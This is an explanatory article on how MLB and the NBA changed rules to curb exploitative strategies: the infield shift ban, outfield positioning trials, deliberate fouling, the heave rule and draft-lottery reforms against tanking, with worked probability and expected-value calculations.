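Kennedy-Shaffer also estimated the rule's effect on individual hitters. A single player has no natural comparison group, so the synthetic control method builds one from players whom the rule should hardly have affected. It takes a weighted average of their records, with the weights chosen so that the average before the change resembles the hitter's own record. Applying the same weights to those players' results after the change gives an estimate of how the hitter would have done without the rule.

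The players of interest were 30 hitters who had faced a shift in at least 75% of their bases-empty plate appearances in 2022, and the comparison players were 58 hitters who had faced one in no more than 15%. Corey Seager had the highest rate, 92.8%. For on-base percentage, his synthetic version was a weighted average of Starling Marte (63%) and Carlos Correa (37%). That average was .305 in 2023, and Seager reached .390, so the estimated effect of the rule was 85 points.

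To see how often a gap like that appears by chance, Kennedy-Shaffer also built a synthetic version of each of the 58 comparison players. None differed from his synthetic version as much as Seager differed from his. That gives a p-value of 0.017, or one in 59, the lowest possible in this test with 58 comparison players.

Seager's 85-point gain in on-base percentage can't all be credited to the rule. His estimated gain in OPS, which adds on-base percentage to slugging percentage (total bases per at-bat), was 271 points. Turning outs into singles would have produced an OPS gain of only about 180 points. The rest must have come from hitting for more power, which has little to do with where the infielders stand. In 2024, under the same rule, his estimated gain was close to zero. The p-value shows that Seager's 2023 was unusual for a player with his record, but the rule is only one of many possible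 reasons.

The 30 heavily shifted players are more informative as a group. More than three-quarters of them had an estimated gain, and the average gain was several times that of the comparison players. Kennedy-Shaffer also analyzed 25 hitters who had faced shifts 15% to 30% of the time and, as expected, found almost no effect on them. But a high shift rate did not reliably predict how much an individual player would gain. Joey Gallo had faced a shift 90% of the time, and his on-base percentage was one point below his synthetic version's. Shohei Ohtani, at 88%, had an estimated gain of 76 points and a similarly large one in 2024.

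### The hits came back on line drives

Most earlier research on the shift concentrated on ground balls, but Baseball Prospectus found that hitters regained more hits on line drives after the limits. Its analyst trained a model on every batted ball of 2021 and 2022 to predict whether a ball would fall for a hit, given its speed, angle and direction. The model thus reflected where fielders stood before the limits. Batters got about 750 more hits in 2023 than it predicted.

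Left-handers had about 500 of the 750 extra hits. Of those, 273 were line drives, only about 122 were ground balls, and most of the rest were low fly balls. The largest gains came just behind the infield, where second basemen used to stand against hard-hitting left-handers. Having a fielder there also let the right fielder play much deeper than usual, as CBS Sports' *MLB rule changes* describes, so the defence covered nearly the whole right side of the field.

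Line drives are also worth more than ground balls. In 2023, 70% of line drives were hits, compared with 24% of ground balls, and many line drives go for two bases. A shift that stopped a few of them could hurt a batter more than expected from the ground-ball figures.

The model accounts for changes in how hard and where batters hit the ball, but the 750 extra hits would also include the effect of anything else that influenced fielding in 2023. The total is therefore a rough upper estimate of what the rule did in its first season. Over 2,430 games, it amounts to about one extra hit every three games, well short of the one or two a night that MLB had hoped for.

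### Why the league's average barely moved

The league's gains did not last. Its batting average rose from .243 in 2022 to .248 in 2023, then fell back to .242 during the 2024 season, according to Paine, in *Was Banning the Shift Ever Going to Help Batting Averages?*. The final average for 2026 was .244. The Ringer's *MLB Has a Plan to Prop Up Batting Averages* (2026) notes that this was the seventh season in a row below .250, which had happened only once before, from 1904 to 1910. MPR News' *MLB testing outfield positioning rules in minors* (2026) compares the two ends of the period:

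| Per team | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batting average | .243 | .244 |
| Hits per game | 8.16 | 8.20 |
| Runs per game | 4.28 | 4.48 |

BABIP followed the same pattern. It was .291 in the spring of 2026, one point higher than in 2022, according to figures from The Athletic quoted in *Three years later how do you feel about banning the infield shift?* (mets360, 2026).

This is consistent with a lasting gain for left-handers, because Kennedy-Shaffer's method measures the gap between left-handers and right-handers, which can stay narrow while both groups get worse. Suppose something unrelated to the shift lowered everyone's BABIP by six points after 2023. Left-handers would drop from .287 to .281 and right-handers from .294 to .288, leaving the gap at seven points, compared with 16 in 2022. With left-handers taking 40% of plate appearances, the overall average would be about .285, almost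 the same as in 2022. The rule would still be helping left-handers, and the league average would be lower without it.

It is not clear why hitters in general did worse. One possible reason is that teams kept getting better at positioning their outfielders, whom the rule did not restrict. Another is that pitchers have come to rely more on sliders and other breaking balls. It is also possible that 2023 was just a good year for hitters.

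Batting average is even harder to change than BABIP because it includes strikeouts. Paine points out that balls in play made up more than 84% of at-bats in the early 1980s but only 72% in 2024.

Teams have also used left-handed batters more. Batters hit from the left side in 39.5% of plate appearances in 2022 and 48.9% by August 2026, counting switch-hitters batting left. The end of the shift is one likely reason, but MLB's article on left-handers lists others. Right-handed pitchers throw more sliders, which left-handers see better, and umpires call fewer strikes on pitches to left-handers just off the outside edge of the plate. The larger share of left-handed plate appearances lowers league BABIP by less than a point, because left-handers still had a lower BABIP than right-handers in 2023.

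### What teams still do

Teams still move their infielders as far as the rule permits. Against a left-handed pull hitter, they usually use a "shade", with the shortstop just on his own side of second base and the other infielders moved in the same direction. Paine reports that teams used shades on about a quarter of plate appearances in 2024. A shortstop standing next to the bag can still reach many balls hit up the middle, but infielders can no longer stand in short right field.

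Some analysts expected shades and new pitching plans to undo much of the rule's effect. Since left-handers kept their gain in 2024, teams either made nearly all their adjustments during the first season or found none that worked well. Baseball Prospectus mapped where fielders stood and found that infielders on almost every team were settling into the same four areas. Batters got fewer hits than before in those areas and more almost everywhere else.

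The rule has made the game look the way MLB wanted, and even some people who doubted its effect on hitting are glad of it. Paine, who describes himself as an early sceptic about the shift's effects, calls the ban a win "just on an aesthetic basis". The mets360 writer would have preferred hitters to solve the problem by bunting or hitting to the opposite field, and sees no reason to reward them for refusing.

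### Limits for outfielders

In autumn 2026 MLB tried a similar rule on outfielders. Joe Martinez, its vice president of on-field strategy, told The Ringer that this was "a bit of a natural progression" from the infield rule, because teams had got so close to the best possible positioning. He wanted outfielders to play in more traditional positions, and he wanted more balls in play and more doubles and triples.

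The test ran in the Arizona Fall League, but only at Salt River Fields in Scottsdale, the one park there with the necessary tracking cameras. Each outfielder had an assigned area, shallower than he would normally choose, and the left and right fielders also had to stand closer to the foul lines. Dark green marks on the grass showed the centre of each area. A fielder could move about three steps in any direction before he was outside it, and a video board behind home plate showed him a white O on green if he was legal, a yellow dash if he was near the edge and a red X if he was out. The penalty applied only if the batter hit the ball to the offending fielder, in which case the umpire decided where to place the batter and runners. Philly Baseball News' *Results Are in For MLB's Outfield Positioning Experiment* (2026) describes the set-up and gives results for the whole season:

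| Both teams, per game at Salt River | Average | Compared with other parks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15.9 | +34% |
| Doubles | nearly 5 | +81% |
| Triples | 2.2 | +236% |

Batters hit balls into the wide gaps and over the outfielders' heads, and one game had five triples, a league record. The outfielders stood so close in that they also caught nearly all the soft fly balls that normally drop for singles. Teo Banks, an outfield prospect for the Washington Nationals, told the Associated Press that the rule took away some of the strategy.

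These effects are far larger than anything the infield limits produced, and an increase of this size in triples is unlikely to be luck alone. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from one ballpark over part of a six-week season. Extra-base hits are more common in some parks than others, so Salt River's own figures from earlier years would be a better comparison. MLB was also testing tighter limits on infielders with the bases empty, which may have added some hits. And the assigned areas were so shallow that they put outfielders in poor positions. A rule that let outfielders play at their usual depth and only stopped them from adjusting to each batter would probably have a much smaller effect.

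MLB would have to settle several things before using the rule in the majors, including where to put the areas in 30 parks of different shapes. The Associated Press reported in October that any change was still years away. The labour dispute could delay it further. The owners, who want a salary cap, locked out the players on 2 December, and Brandt and Blum (2026), in *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season*, report that the dispute threatens opening day on 24 March and perhaps the whole season. The two sides had no further meetings planned when *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026) appeared.

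## Fouls as a strategy in the NBA

MLB stopped the shift by making certain positions illegal, but the NBA couldn't treat deliberate fouls the same way because fouls are already illegal. Each foul carries a fixed penalty, and a team that considers the penalty small enough to accept can commit the foul openly. This is an exploit rather than cheating because the rules state the penalty and the team hides nothing. The league can respond by increasing the penalty or by changing which contact counts as a foul, and it did both between 2016 and 2022. In 2025 it addressed players' reluctance to take very long shots by changing only how scorekeepers record a miss.

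### The price of a foul

A possession starts when a team gets the ball and ends when the other team gets it. Both teams have almost the same number of possessions in a game, so analysts judge an offence by its points per possession. The Atlanta Hawks averaged 1.089 in the 2014–15 season, according to *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015).

Analysts can estimate a team's possessions from its totals for a game. They add its shots and turnovers, subtract its offensive rebounds (those it took from its own misses), and add a fraction of its free throws, since only the last free throw in a set can end a possession. An updated appendix to *Decomposing Basketball Team Efficiency Using the Four Factors and Shapley Values* (2023) puts that fraction at 0.425 for 2024–25. A team with 88 shots, 13 turnovers, 10 offensive rebounds and 24 free throws would have had about 101 possessions.

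A free throw is an unguarded shot worth one point. Once a team has committed four fouls in a quarter, its opponents are in the "bonus", and almost any further foul by the defence gives them two free throws, even if nobody was shooting. The defence can then foul the opponents' worst free-throw shooter on the court so that he has to take the shots.

Let *V* be the opponents' usual points per possession, *p* the chance that the fouled player makes each free throw, and *r* the chance that his team rebounds the ball if he misses the second. A rebound gives his team a fresh chance to score, worth about *V*. Fouling him pays when

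2*p* + (1 − *p*)*rV* < *V*

If the opponents score 1.09 points per possession and rebound 12% of their missed second free throws, fouling a 45% shooter gives them an expected 0.97 points, with 0.90 from the two free throws and 0.07 from rebounds (0.55 × 0.12 × 1.09). The foul therefore saves the defence 0.12 points. The break-even free-throw percentage is 51%, or 54.5% if one ignores rebounds. It rises from 51% to 54% against an offence that scores 1.15 points per possession, so the growth of three-point shooting made more players worth fouling because it made offences more productive. The Washington Times (2016) described the tactic as a counter to offences built on the three-pointer.

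A team can easily lose the 0.12 points it saves by fouling, because the free throws give the shooter's teammates time to get back and organise their defence for the next possession. An analysis at ESPN Today followed both teams' possessions after 222 deliberate fouls on poor shooters in one season to estimate this loss. Opponents committed 109 of those fouls against DeAndre Jordan of the Los Angeles Clippers. Deliberate fouls also count towards the six that put a player out of the game.

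A team that is ahead may want to foul even when doing so gives up points on average. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) gives the example of opponents who make 50% of their two-point shots and 55% of their free throws. They average 1.0 points from a two-point shot, scoring either zero or two. Two free throws average 1.1 points, but they yield exactly one point about half the time, so the variance is about half as large. By fouling, the leading team gives up an extra tenth of a point per possession but makes a lucky run by its opponents less likely. In the paper's model, this raises the team's chance of winning if the lead is not too small and not too much time remains.

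### Hack-a-Shaq and the last two minutes

Opponents used the tactic so often against Shaquille O'Neal, the Los Angeles Lakers' centre, that it became known as Hack-a-Shaq. By the 2015–16 season it was more common than ever. In a January 2016 game, the Houston Rockets fouled Andre Drummond of the Detroit Pistons 12 times in the first three minutes of the third quarter, Yardbarker reports. They could foul Drummond even when he didn't have the ball, and often did so well away from it. Coaches used the tactic even though they disliked it. After his team and Portland fouled each other this way in a playoff game, Steve Kerr of the Golden State Warriors called the rule allowing it the "stupidest rule in the league".

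The league already had a stiffer penalty for fouls away from the ball, but only in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter and of overtime. The fouled team got one free throw and kept the ball. Even with a 45% shooter at the line, the free throw and the possession were together worth 0.45 + 1.09 = 1.54 points, against 0.97 under the ordinary penalty, so the defence had no reason to commit the foul. In July 2016 the governors voted to extend the rule "to the last two minutes of each period" (league wording, quoted in CBS Sports' *NBA implements rule changes to the 'Hack-a' intentional fouling strategy*). They applied the same penalty to any foul the defence commits before the player throwing the ball in from out of bounds releases it. Referees would also treat a dangerous deliberate foul, such as jumping on an opponent's back, as a flagrant foul, which carries a heavier punishment.

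The new rules left the incentive to foul deliberately unchanged for the first ten minutes of every quarter. Kiki VanDeWeghe, then the league's head of basketball operations, said the rules should curb the increase in deliberate fouls "without eliminating the strategy entirely", according to Lincoln Daily News.

Some owners thought that even this went too far, since players could solve the problem by improving, and a player who goes from making 45% of his free throws to 55% is no longer worth fouling. Mark Cuban, who owned the Dallas Mavericks, voted against the change. "Rewarding incompetence is never a good business strategy," he told Youngmisuk (2016), in *NBA tries to curb 'hack-a' strategy by tweaking away-from-play rules*. A columnist for FIBA, basketball's world federation, agreed that the five to ten players affected should practise, but argued that the NBA sells entertainment and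 that nobody enjoys watching them miss.

Commissioner Adam Silver called the change a compromise and gave a better answer to Cuban. The league's data showed that teams often used these fouls at the end of a quarter, against players who were not especially bad shooters, to gain another possession. Suppose the opponents have the ball with 20 seconds left and can hold it for the last shot, worth an average of 1.09 points. Fouling a 75% shooter gives up an average of 1.5 points, but the fouling team gets the last possession. If that is worth one point, its net loss is only 0.5. Even a perfect shooter would be worth fouling on these numbers, since the net loss would be one point rather than 1.09, so more practice wouldn't end these fouls. "Learn to shoot" is therefore a weak objection to penalising end-of-quarter fouls, though it is a fair reply to complaints about fouls in the middle of a quarter,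 which the league left alone.

Silver forecast that the changes would remove "roughly 45 percent" of fouls away from the ball. FanSided (2016) found a smaller share in play-by-play records from before the change, which listed 256 deliberate fouls in the last two minutes of the first three quarters, 368 earlier in those quarters and 315 in the fourth. The last two minutes of the first three quarters, which the change newly covered, therefore accounted for 27% of the total. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since FanSided's total also included deliberate fouls on players with the ball, which the change did not affect. The records are also unreliable because scorekeepers have to decide which fouls to enter as deliberate, as FanSided's *Examining the State of Hack-A-Shaq* (2016) had warned.

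FanSided's figures also show why the last two minutes mattered. Teams reached the bonus at some point in the quarter 83% of the time, but they reached it with more than two minutes left only 50% of the time, and only 32% of the time in first quarters. A coach who wanted to hack earlier usually had to waste several fouls first.

Silver's 45% was a forecast, but the tactic survived. The San Antonio Spurs used it against Mitchell Robinson of the New York Knicks in the June 2026 NBA Finals, according to Sports Illustrated's *Spurs Use Hack-a-Mitch Strategy to Limit Knicks Offense* (2026). Robinson has since joined the Boston Celtics, and the Knicks, who put up with the tactic for eight years, don't plan to use it on him, according to Daily Knicks' *Knicks taking the high road with popular Hack-a-Mitch strategy* (2026).

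A rule that the NBA tried in its 2026 summer leagues could weaken one of the motives for hacking. WWWZ-FM's *NBA to test 'one free throw' rule in summer leagues* (2026) reports that a fouled player took a single free throw worth one, two or three points instead of a separate shot for each point, except in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter and in overtime. The league said it wanted to speed up games. The rule doesn't change the average value of hacking, because a 45% shooter who would have taken two free throws still averages 0.90 points. But he now scores either two points or none, so the variance is twice that of two separate shots and about the same as that of an ordinary two-point attempt. A leading team could therefore no longer foul to make the game more predictable.

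### Moves that draw a foul

Good free-throw shooters want defenders to foul them. An 85% shooter averages 1.7 points from two free throws, and 2.55 from the three he gets when fouled on a three-point attempt. By 2021 some of the league's best scorers had learned to create the contact themselves, and referees were penalising the defender for it.

The league announced an "interpretive change in the officiating of overt, abrupt, or abnormal non-basketball moves" for the 2021–22 season, in the wording given by theScore's *NBA alters rules to limit fouls on 'non-basketball moves'*. Bleacher Report lists the league's four examples:

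- a shooter launches himself or leans into a defender at an abnormal angle;
- a player with the ball abruptly veers sideways or backwards into a defender;
- a shooter kicks out a leg at an abnormal angle;
- a player hooks the defender with his off-arm, the one not controlling the ball, often while attempting a shot.

Referees would now either ignore the contact or call a foul on the attacker. Monty McCutchen, who heads the league's referee training, said the rules themselves had not changed, according to NBC Sports' *We want basketball to be played, not manipulated*. He illustrated the new interpretation with video, including a play on which Stephen Curry had won a foul by jumping sideways into Donte DiVincenzo, which would now be a foul on Curry.

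This change lowered the chance of getting a free throw without changing what one was worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a player who throws himself at a defender gets 1.7 points if the referee calls a foul on the defender, and otherwise has a poor shot worth 0.5. The move beats an ordinary possession if the referee calls that foul at least half the time. If the referee calls it one time in ten and penalises the player three times in ten, the move is worth less than half a point.

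The two players most associated with such moves, James Harden and Trae Young, attempted fewer free throws, as the league intended. Defector reported partway through the season that Harden was attempting 7.5 per 100 possessions, after a decade in which he had never averaged fewer than 9.6. Young's numbers had fallen steeply too. A player's health or role in the team can also affect his numbers over part of a season.

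League-wide totals are less useful for judging the change, because players draw most fouls in other ways. The San Juan Daily Star reports that fouls were roughly flat over the five years before 2025–26. That season, free-throw attempts per shot rose 15%, from 0.243 the year before to 0.279. The article attributes the rise to wider changes in how teams play, so the increase doesn't prove that the 2021 moves came back.

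Several stars also became skilled at using the off-arm to push the defender away and make room for a jump shot. The push was already a foul, but referees called it inconsistently, and in September 2026 the league told them to watch for it more closely. Sports Illustrated's *The NBA's First Preseason Game Showed Off One Key Rule Change* (2026) reports that Scottie Barnes of the Toronto Raptors was called for a push within two minutes of the first preseason game, and that referees would have let it go a year earlier.

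The 2026 instructions also covered flopping, or exaggerating contact to win a call. In the first week of the season, teams made 22.3 free throws per 100 shots, down from 24.3 in the same week of 2025, according to Daily Knicks' *NBA's officiating crackdown is helping Jalen Brunson beat the foul-baiter allegations* (2026), though one week is too little to judge by. Brunson, whom many fans accuse of baiting referees, was getting more free throws than before, 9.2 per 36 minutes against 5.9. He had played only a handful of games, but if the increase lasts, it would suggest that he had been drawing fouls mainly through footwork.

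### The take foul

In a fast break, a team that has just won the ball runs up the court before the defence can get back. Fast breaks often end in dunks, and spectators love them. A defender could stop one by grabbing an opponent, which was called a take foul because he was "taking" the foul on purpose. If the defenders had not yet committed enough fouls for the attackers to get free throws, the attackers only got the ball back at the side of the court and had to start again against a full defence.

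Since the 2022–23 season, when a defender commits a "transition take foul", the attacking team gets one free throw, which any of its players on the court may take, and keeps the ball. Deseret News reports that the league defines this foul as one in which a defender trying to stop a transition scoring opportunity "does not make a play on the ball". Such an opportunity exists when the attackers are continuously advancing the ball after a change of possession and have an advantage from the speed of the play, the defenders' positions or both.

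The table shows what each outcome is worth to the attackers, assuming that an average fast break yields 1.3 points.

| What the defender does | Expected points for the attackers |
|---|---|
| Lets the fast break go on | 1.30 |
| Fouls under the old rule, attackers not in the bonus | 1.09 |
| Fouls under the old rule, attackers in the bonus, 75% shooter | 1.50 |
| Fouls under the new rule, 85% shooter | 1.94 |

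Under the old rule, fouling to stop a fast break helped the defense only before the bonus, which usually meant for most of the quarter. On these numbers, it never helps under the new rule, since a fast break would have to be worth almost two points before the defense gained from the foul.

The governors approved the change unanimously, as theScore's *NBA approves heightened penalty for transition take fouls* reports, whereas the 2016 vote had been split. Associated Press' *NBA stiffens take foul penalty* (2022) says the change ended years of discussion. The votes probably differed partly because nobody could blame the players being fouled, who had made no mistake on the fast break and could not have prevented the fouls by practicing more.

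The new penalty doesn't apply in the last two minutes of the fourth quarter or of overtime, according to Uproxx. Trailing teams foul then to stop the clock, a tactic that basketball has long accepted. A defender who reaches for the ball and misses also avoids the penalty, because that counts as an ordinary foul. Defenders therefore have a reason to make a deliberate foul look like a failed steal, and the referee has to judge which it was. Based on the arithmetic, there should be far fewer take fouls, but the size of the drop also depends on how well referees make that judgement.

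### Long shots at the buzzer

The 2025 change concerned players who protected their own statistics at their team's expense. When a quarter is about to end and a player has the ball far from the basket, his team loses almost nothing if he shoots and misses. But scorekeepers used to count the miss against him, which lowered his shooting percentage. CBS Sports points out that some players have contract bonuses that depend on that percentage.

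Many players therefore held on to the ball or released it just too late. In a 2009 profile, the writer Michael Lewis described the forward Shane Battier as unusually indifferent to his own statistics, but Battier protected his shooting percentage by releasing his long shots a moment after the buzzer. Yardbarker (2025), which recalls the profile, counts nine long "heaves" by Kevin Durant in 17 seasons, with only one in each of the two seasons in which he led the league in shots.

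Since the 2025–26 season, scorekeepers have charged a missed heave to the team rather than the player. According to Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages*, the rule covers shots taken from at least 36 feet in the final three seconds of any of the first three quarters, on plays that began in the shooting team's own half. The player still gets credit if the shot goes in.

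The league changed only how it calculates a player's shooting percentage, which now leaves out missed heaves but counts made ones. A heave is still worth three points, and a player may still decline to take one. Shooting percentage is supposed to measure how well someone shoots, but players had begun to turn down useful shots to keep it high. A desperate throw from 60 feet is weak evidence of how well a player shoots, so leaving out the misses probably makes the percentage a slightly better measure, even though counting the makes inflates it a little.

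Players responded at once. They attempted 294 heaves through November 2025, up from 151 over the same period of 2024, according to league data in an article at DNVR, a Denver sports site. An earlier trial in the G League had increased heaves by 44%. The new scoring probably caused most of the increase, since heaves are easy to count and players had no other obvious reason to change so suddenly.

The extra heaves hardly affected results. Players have made 3.7% of their shots from beyond half-court since 2013–14, so each attempt is worth about 0.11 points, and the 143 extra attempts should add about 16 points across the league. Players made seven heaves, up from three. This gave the league more of what it wanted, which was the occasional spectacular basket and a contest that lasted until the buzzer.

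All eight players DNVR's reporter asked liked the change. The basketball commentator Zach Lowe hated it, for much the same reason Cuban had opposed the limits on Hack-a-Shaq. Lowe had enjoyed seeing which players cared more about winning than about their shooting percentages, and thought the league was excusing the others. Mark Daigneault, who coaches the Oklahoma City Thunder, complained that players hurrying to heave the ball were taking extra steps without dribbling, which is illegal, and that referees were not yet looking for it because they had never expected anyone to shoot.

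## Draft lotteries and the reward for losing

The NBA draft, which distributes new players among teams, can affect how a team plays for months, whereas a foul or a refused shot affects one play. This is because, for most of the league's history, teams that lost more games have had a better chance of getting the best new player.

### What the draft is for

In the draft each summer, teams take turns choosing from the players entering the league. A team's place in the order is its pick, and teams can trade picks years in advance. By tradition the weakest teams choose first, which is supposed to even out the league over time and keep those teams' fans interested. Early picks are especially valuable in basketball, where one star can play most of every game and turn a bad team into a good one.

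The league cannot directly measure how weak a team is, so it uses the team's record as a proxy. That works as long as every team is trying to win. But a team with no hope of reaching the playoffs gains little from another win and may get a better pick from another loss. Tanking means losing on purpose, or fielding a weaker team, to gain a later advantage. The usual method, according to Hoops Rumors, is for teams out of contention to stop playing their best players in the second half of the season. Once several teams do this, the league can no longer tell from their records which of them really needs help.

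### From a coin toss to weighted odds

From 1966 to 1984, the worst teams in the NBA's two conferences tossed a coin for the first pick. In 1984 the Houston Rockets lost 17 of their last 22 games. In one overtime loss near the end, they played Elvin Hayes, who was 36 and averaging less than 13 minutes a game, for all 53 minutes. Houston won the toss and picked Hakeem Olajuwon, a future star. According to CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery*, rivals' suspicions of deliberate losing led the league to adopt a lottery for 1985.

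That first lottery gave all seven teams outside the playoffs the same chance at each of the first seven picks. Commissioner David Stern thought it would end talk of teams gaining by losing. Bob Ferry, general manager of the Washington Bullets, was less sure and warned that a team which could barely make the playoffs might now prefer to miss them. A team already out of the playoffs gained nothing from extra losses, but dropping out of the last playoff place raised a team's chance of the first pick from zero to one in seven.

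The equal odds also did little for the weakest teams. Golden State won only 22 games in 1984–85 and fell to the seventh pick. From 1987 the league drew only the first three picks and assigned the rest by record, so the worst team could fall no lower than fourth. In 1990 it weighted the draw. The worst of 11 teams got 11 of the 66 balls, the next-worst got ten, and so on down to one. Orlando, which had won the 1992 lottery, won again in 1993 with a single ball after a season of 41 wins and 41 losses. Other teams were furious. To make such a result less likely, the league raised the worst team's chance of winning from 16.7% to 25%, which also increased the reward for losing.

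| First draft under the rule | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Lowest chance in the lottery | Picks drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 7 |
| 1987 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 3 |
| 1990 | 16.7% | 1.5% | 3 |
| 1994 | 25% | 0.5% | 3 |
| 2019 | 14% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 2027 | 5.4% | 2.7% | 16 |

The 1994 odds lasted, with small adjustments for new teams, until the Philadelphia 76ers spent several years losing on purpose. Sam Hinkie, who took over as general manager in 2013, traded established players for picks and drafted prospects who were too injured to play right away. Television money probably made this affordable. The league's income from national contracts rose from $9 million a year in the mid-1970s to about $940 million by 2012–13, so a bad team depended less on ticket sales.

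The NBA tried to flatten the lottery odds in 2014, but only 17 of the 30 team governors voted for the change, which needed 23 votes. Sam Presti of Oklahoma City had reportedly persuaded others that small-market teams, which struggle to sign stars, needed high picks to rebuild. A milder version passed in 2017 and took effect with the 2019 draft. It gave each of the three worst teams a 14% chance of the first pick.

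CBS Sports says that change helped spread tanking, because the chances taken from the worst teams went to other teams. The odds support this for only part of the standings. The table shows how many percentage points finishing one place lower added to a team's chance of the first pick.

| Move in the standings | Just before 2019 | 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-worst to worst | 5.1 | 0 |
| Fifth-worst to fourth-worst | 3.1 | 2.0 |
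| Eighth-worst to seventh-worst | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tenth-worst to ninth-worst | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Twelfth-worst to eleventh-worst | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Losing became more rewarding for the better teams in the lottery and less rewarding for the bad ones, at least in terms of the first pick. The worst teams still had a reason to keep losing, because with four picks drawn, the worst team could fall no lower than fifth, while the third-worst could fall to seventh. CBS Sports also points to new contract rules that encouraged stars to stay with their teams. This left fewer good players to sign, so teams relied more on the draft, and different lottery odds would not have changed that.

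### Evidence that teams respond

Teams that have missed the playoffs may lose because they are bad or dispirited, so a run of defeats is weak evidence that they are losing on purpose. To separate these explanations, Taylor and Trogdon compared three seasons with different draft rules in *Losing to Win* (2002): 1983–84, when the order still followed the standings; 1984–85, when every lottery team had equal odds; and 1989–90, the first season with weighted odds. Disappointment should be about the same in all three. If teams lose to improve their draft prospects, the extra losing should fade in the second season and return in the third. Taylor and Trogdon found strong evidence that teams were more likely to lose when losing improved their draft prospects.

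One season under each rule is a small sample, and the league could have differed in other ways from year to year. But later work supports the finding. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (Csató, 2022) cites a 2010 study by Price and colleagues that reached the same result with more NBA data, and a 2019 study by Fornwagner that identified a concrete losing strategy in the National Hockey League. Fornwagner's result helps distinguish deliberate losing from low morale, because a dispirited team would be unlikely to lose according to a plan.

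### The 2025–26 season

By 2026 tanking was easy to suspect. Five teams (Washington, Indiana, Memphis, Brooklyn and Utah) won less than 18% of their games after the All-Star break in February, the most teams ever to do so badly after the break, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA's board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). CBS Sports quotes the journalist Tom Haberstroh's count that nine tanking teams won 12 games and lost 167 against the league's other 21 teams over part of the season. Weak teams seldom lose 93% of their games against stronger ones. The coming draft class was also unusually good, which increased the reward for losing.

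In two February games, Utah took its stars Lauri Markkanen and Jaren Jackson Jr. off before the fourth quarter and never sent them back, although both were fit to play and the games were still close. The league had introduced a player participation policy in 2023 to stop teams from resting healthy stars. Both players had taken part in the games, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tankers beware* (2026) suggests that Utah had found a loophole in the policy. The league fined Utah $500,000 anyway, for "conduct detrimental to the league", as RTHK's *NBA fines Jazz, Pacers amid 'tanking' turmoil* (2026) reports. It fined Indiana $100,000 under the participation policy for holding three starters out of a game against Utah.

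Utah won one of the two games anyway. It had a particular reason to avoid wins, because it could have lost a top-eight pick by winning too many. It got the second pick in the draft, and half a million dollars was a small price for that, given that another NBA team had sold for $2 billion back in 2014.

### The 3-2-1 lottery

On 28 May 2026 the governors approved a new lottery by 29 votes to 1. It applies to the 2027, 2028 and 2029 drafts, after which the governors must vote again. The lottery is named after the number of balls a team can have. That number depends partly on the play-in, a short knockout contest for the last two playoff places in each conference. The top six teams in a conference qualify directly. The seventh and eighth play each other, and the winner qualifies. The loser plays for the remaining place against the winner of a game between the ninth and tenth.

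| Teams | Number | Balls each | Total balls | Chance of first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5.4% |
| Fourth-worst to tenth-worst | 7 | 3 | 21 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 8 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.7% |
| All | 16 | | 37 | |

There are 37 balls in all, so a team with three balls has an 8.1% chance (3/37), a team with two has a 5.4% chance, and a team with one has a 2.7% chance. The seven teams with three balls each have a combined chance of 57%.

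The league will draw all 16 picks this way, so the number of balls matters beyond the first pick. If every pick comes from the balls of the teams still waiting, a team with *a* balls goes ahead of a team with *b* balls with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A team's average place is therefore one plus its chances of falling behind each of the other 15. For a team with three balls, that is

1 + 6 × 1/2 + 7 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/4 = 7.3

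The same calculation gives an average pick of 8.9 for a team with two balls and 11.4 for a team with one. These averages don't account for other rules. The three worst teams can't fall below 12th, which improves their average somewhat. No team can win the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row. The league can also reduce a team's odds or move its pick if it decides the team has been tanking.

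Memphis cast the only vote against. Hoops Rumors suggests it may have done so because it had acquired rights to Utah's 2027 pick. The limit on top-five picks counts the 2025 and 2026 drafts and stays with a pick after a trade. Utah picked fifth and then second in those drafts, so its 2027 pick can't be in the top five.

### Where the incentive went

Under the new system, another loss no longer improves a team's odds across most of the lottery. The three worst teams have equal odds, as do the fourth- through tenth-worst. A loss that drops a team from fourth-worst to third-worst now lowers its odds, because the team gets one fewer lottery ball.

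But a team that finishes 11th in its conference instead of tenth usually gains a lottery ball. Its chance of the first pick rises from 5.4% to 8.1%, and its average pick improves from 8.9 to 7.3. Under the previous odds, dropping one place in that part of the standings added about one percentage point or less, so the reward for falling out of the top ten has roughly tripled. Writing before the season in *Watching for drop-outs*, Ziller (2026) expected tanking to move up the standings to these teams. Ferry described a similar problem before the first lottery.

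The tenth-placed team has to win two games to reach the playoffs. If it has a 40% chance of winning each, it qualifies 16% of the time. Falling to 11th gives up that chance but raises its chance of the first pick by 2.7 percentage points. Counting only the first pick, dropping out makes sense if that pick is worth at least about six times as much as a playoff place. Counting later picks would lower that threshold. Some teams would drop out in a year with an outstanding prospect, but few would in a weak year. Ninth- and tenth-placed teams also keep their two lottery balls if they reach the playoffs, which makes staying in the race more attractive than it was for the borderline teams Ferry had in mind.

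Traded picks can give a team another reason to lose. Teams often trade a pick with protection, meaning that they keep it if it lands within an agreed range. One extra win can move the pick out of that range and hand it to the other team. In 2023 Dallas gave up its last two games while it could still have qualified for the postseason, mainly to keep a protected pick. The new rules ban protection only for picks 12 to 15.

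### The first weeks of 2026–27

In November, Bennett (2026) thought the new odds might be working but it was too early to tell (*NBA's anti-tanking rules are showcasing a bigger problem in the league*). By 1 December, Engelmann (2026) saw more teams trying to win than in recent years, and named 11th in the conference as the best place to finish (*The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*). Executives expected fewer bad teams to sell off their good players, according to Orlando Magic Daily (2026) (*New NBA lottery system may give Orlando Magic an unexpected advantage*).

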